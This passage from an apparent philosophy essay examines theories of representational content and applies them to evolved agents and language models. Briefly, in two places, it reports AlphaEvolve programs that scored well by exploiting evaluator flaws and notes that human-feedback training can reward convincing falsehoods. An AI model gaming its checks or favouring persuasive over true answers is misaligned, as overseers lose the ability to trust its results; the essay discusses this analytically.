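The second premise requires the search to have selected states *for* tracking something. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting only the smallest fall through its holes. If all the smallest balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not for colour. Similarly, a node might carry information about falling blocks only because that information came along with something else that improved the score. To rule this out, researchers could scramble the node's information in the generation in which the node first appeared. If the agents then lost their advantage, selection favoured the information.

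Even when selection clearly favoured a state for tracking something, it can be hard to say what it was tracking. The standard example is the frog's bug detectors. Jerry Fodor imagined a habitat in which all small, dark, moving things are flies and all flies are small, dark and moving. There, the frog does equally well whether we describe it as snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things, so selection doesn't seem to favour one description over the other.

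Millikan and Neander each have an answer. For Millikan, the frog's tongue did its job in the past only when there was something nutritious to catch, so the signal means "frog food". For Neander, the eye can't detect nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so, and the signal means "something small, dark and moving". Nicholas Agar combined the two, while Manolo Martínez argued that the signal represents the natural kind whose members share these features. They disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet:

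| Account | What the signal means | Is it wrong about a pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Martínez | Something like "a fly" | Yes |

On Neander's account, frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

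Paul Pietroski invented a case that favours Neander's view. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, and argues that a theory that lets states represent only visible features would have trouble explaining how a tortoise could think of something as food.

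The same question arises for the block-catching agents. Suppose a node comes on when a small block is falling and makes the agent move underneath it. On Neander's theory, the node should mean "small block", because the block's size causes the sensor readings that switch the node on. On Millikan's, it should mean something like "block worth catching", because moving underneath helped the agent only when the block was worth catching. In the experiment, the small blocks were always the ones worth catching. If the researchers reversed the rule and penalised agents for catching small blocks, the node would at first be wrong about those blocks on Millikan's theory but still right on Neander's.

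Neither theory can settle every case. Blocks in the experiment were always two or four squares wide, so nothing in the agents' history distinguishes "two wide" from "not four wide". Researchers could drop a block three squares wide and see whether the node comes on, but they would have no basis for saying whether that response was correct. Karl Bergman thinks this indeterminacy is harmless in frogs because it resembles ordinary vagueness. It matters more for a program that people want to use in new conditions. Researchers can reduce it by adding blocks of other widths to the test, which gives later generations a history that distinguishes the two contents.

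Selection by score may also favour programs that track the wrong thing. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs did well only at the points the evaluator checked. If selection gave their states any content, that content was about those points, not the mathematical problem.

### The engineers' purposes and nature's

A sceptic can accept both premises and still say that the resulting content is derived. The researchers chose to count catching small blocks as success. If they had rewarded catching large blocks instead, the search would have produced different states with different functions. According to the older encyclopedia entry, selection can explain content in purely natural terms only if it does not depend on anyone's intentions, and searches appear to break this rule.

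Daniel Dennett answered this kind of objection in a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy and avoid dangers for four centuries, in conditions you can't foresee, so you build it to learn and make its own plans. On the sceptic's view, the robot's states have only derived meaning, because it exists to serve your purposes. But Richard Dawkins had described animals, including people, as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett concluded that if the robot's states have only derived meaning, ours do too.

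The comparison isn't exact, because genes don't want anything. A sceptic could say that human thoughts have original meaning because nobody intended anything when natural selection shaped our brains. But this makes original meaning depend heavily on who did the selecting. Breeders chose foxhounds for their ability to follow a scent, and nobody thinks that what a foxhound smells is about foxes only because its breeders intended it to be.

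The rule against intentions is also meant only to keep a theory of how meaning first arose from being circular, as it would be if it assumed someone who already had thoughts. Once there are people with thoughts, a theory can say without circularity that their choices gave a new system a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly separate how a state came to have meaning from whether it has meaning without an interpreter. Nobody could learn anything from ink marks if everybody forgot how to read, but the block-catching agent's nodes would go on guiding it to small blocks even if everybody forgot about it. The engineers' choice of score is therefore a weak reason for calling the agent's content derived.

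*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a state has meaning of its own only if it is meaningful *for the subject* that has it. A foxhound probably meets this standard, since finding the fox matters to it. It's much less clear that anything matters to the block-catching agent.

### Coping and caring

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were wrong to start from representations. From the 1960s on, he argued that skilled people mostly respond to a situation directly, without consulting rules or an internal picture of it. For example, someone looking at a large painting may feel too close to it and step back until the view seems right, without first representing the correct distance. Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks than about programs made of explicit rules, since networks can learn to respond without storing rules. But he doubted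 that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a similar body.

A search can produce skilled responses without much representation. Randall Beer's agents, which learned to approach one shape and avoid another, may be an example. Language models are a problem for Dreyfus's second claim, because they have neither bodies nor needs like ours, yet they generalise in ways that people often find sensible. His supporters could reply that the models learned this from text written by people who have both, so the search still depended indirectly on human bodies.

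"The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," John Haugeland wrote in 1979. His later work explains what giving a damn involves. A chess player who sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally can't just accept it, because rooks don't move that way. She has to find out whether she misread the board, her opponent cheated, or they are playing some other game. Haugeland thought that a creature's states are about objects only if it holds itself to standards like these. He argued that biological functions determine whether a mechanism is working properly, but not whether it has got something right.

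On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong even if its eyes work perfectly. But the frog doesn't treat the snap as a mistake or try to find out what went wrong. The difference between making a mistake and treating it as one is central to Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith calls what current machines do "reckoning" and contrasts it with judgment, which requires a system to care about the difference between its representations and the world, and to defer to the world when they conflict.

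A search that rewards success sets a standard for its programs, but that standard can remain entirely outside them. In the block-catching experiment, nothing in the agent has to change when it misses a block, and it moves the same way whether its score will make it a parent or eliminate it. A rat that fails to find food, by contrast, gets hungry. Engineers could narrow this gap by scoring agents on tasks in which stored information often goes out of date, since the search would then favour agents that check their records against their sensors and correct them.

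Such agents would do part of what Smith asks for, but they might still not care about being right, because they would have learned to check only where checking improved the score. When AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted wrong answers, the search kept the programs that exploited the mistake, whereas we would expect a mathematician who noticed it to report it. Caring about the truth would help a program survive this kind of selection only where true answers score higher than merely convincing ones.

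### Do language models' states have content?

The dispute about language models depends on the same premises. A model first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, so it might seem that training could only make its internal states track text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting text isn't enough to give those states meaning. They look for causal connections to the world and for a history that gives states the right function. They don't rely on the evidence that models' internal states for colours and cities are arranged much like the colours and cities themselves, because it is too easy to find a mapping between two sets of things.

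The causal connections run through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned about it from others, who learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops the related idea that when people use words to refer to things, this leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

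Coelho Mollo and Millière find the relevant history in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by criteria that often include truthfulness, and training makes the kinds of answer they rank highly more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a misrepresentation and not merely an unlikely string of words. More tentatively, they suggest that a network trained only on Othello moves could acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because it has to learn the game to predict the text.

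The frog's problem also arises when training relies on people's rankings of answers. People rank answers by what they believe, so training also rewards false statements that they find convincing. This leaves it unclear whether the function is to say what is true or what the raters would accept, since their approval determines the reward when the two differ. The case for truth is stronger when the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof, because then the answer has to work.

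On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, contact with the world can help give a system's internal states meaning, but only if the results of that contact shape those states. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, has a kind of sight, but they find nothing in its training that would give it the function of representing the world accurately. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that the robot carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they don't help give its states meaning. In another experiment, an agent in a virtual room learned the names of unfamiliar objects, such as "dax", through training that rewarded it for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer to those objects.

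Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement was false, even if everyone else could see the cricket bat and thought she meant that. So her intention determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models can't have such intentions, even implicit ones, partly because a model encodes the letters of "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat.

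That is true only of the numbers the model starts with. Its later layers combine them with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" leads to different internal states in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that an implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet looks like a candidate. Their better argument is that models learn to predict text, so such a feature might track talk about the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

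Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a speaker needs very little to refer to something. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. Even if she believes nothing else about Peano, she says something false about him when she repeats the claim. The name refers to him because she got it from people who use it that way, and language models get their names from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a case of Saul Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark also got it from other people, but isn't referring to the emperor. They argue that speakers must intend to use a name as others do. Training does push a model to use "Napoleon" as its sources did, but the two sides disagree about whether that can take the place of an intention.

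Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the most generous view of language models, that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding, though they make no claim about consciousness. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that these abilities imply a set of connected mental states. Answering a question implies knowledge, for example, and knowledge implies belief. Some sceptics object that models lack grounding, a body or original meaning. Cappelen and Dever reply that the models either have these things or don't need them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical theories contain assumptions about human beings.

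The argument is weakest where it infers a network of mental states from one of them. GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme showed that abilities that go together in people can occur separately in language models, so the inference isn't safe. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are fallible too, which is true, but human failures rarely follow this pattern.

A theory of content doesn't show that a system has a mind either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Jumbly Grindrod's argument, based on Millikan's theory, that the words models produce are about things in the world. The paper objects that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the models have minds. On Millikan's theory, a honeybee's dance is about nectar, but this alone gives us no reason to think that the bee has opinions about where the nectar is.
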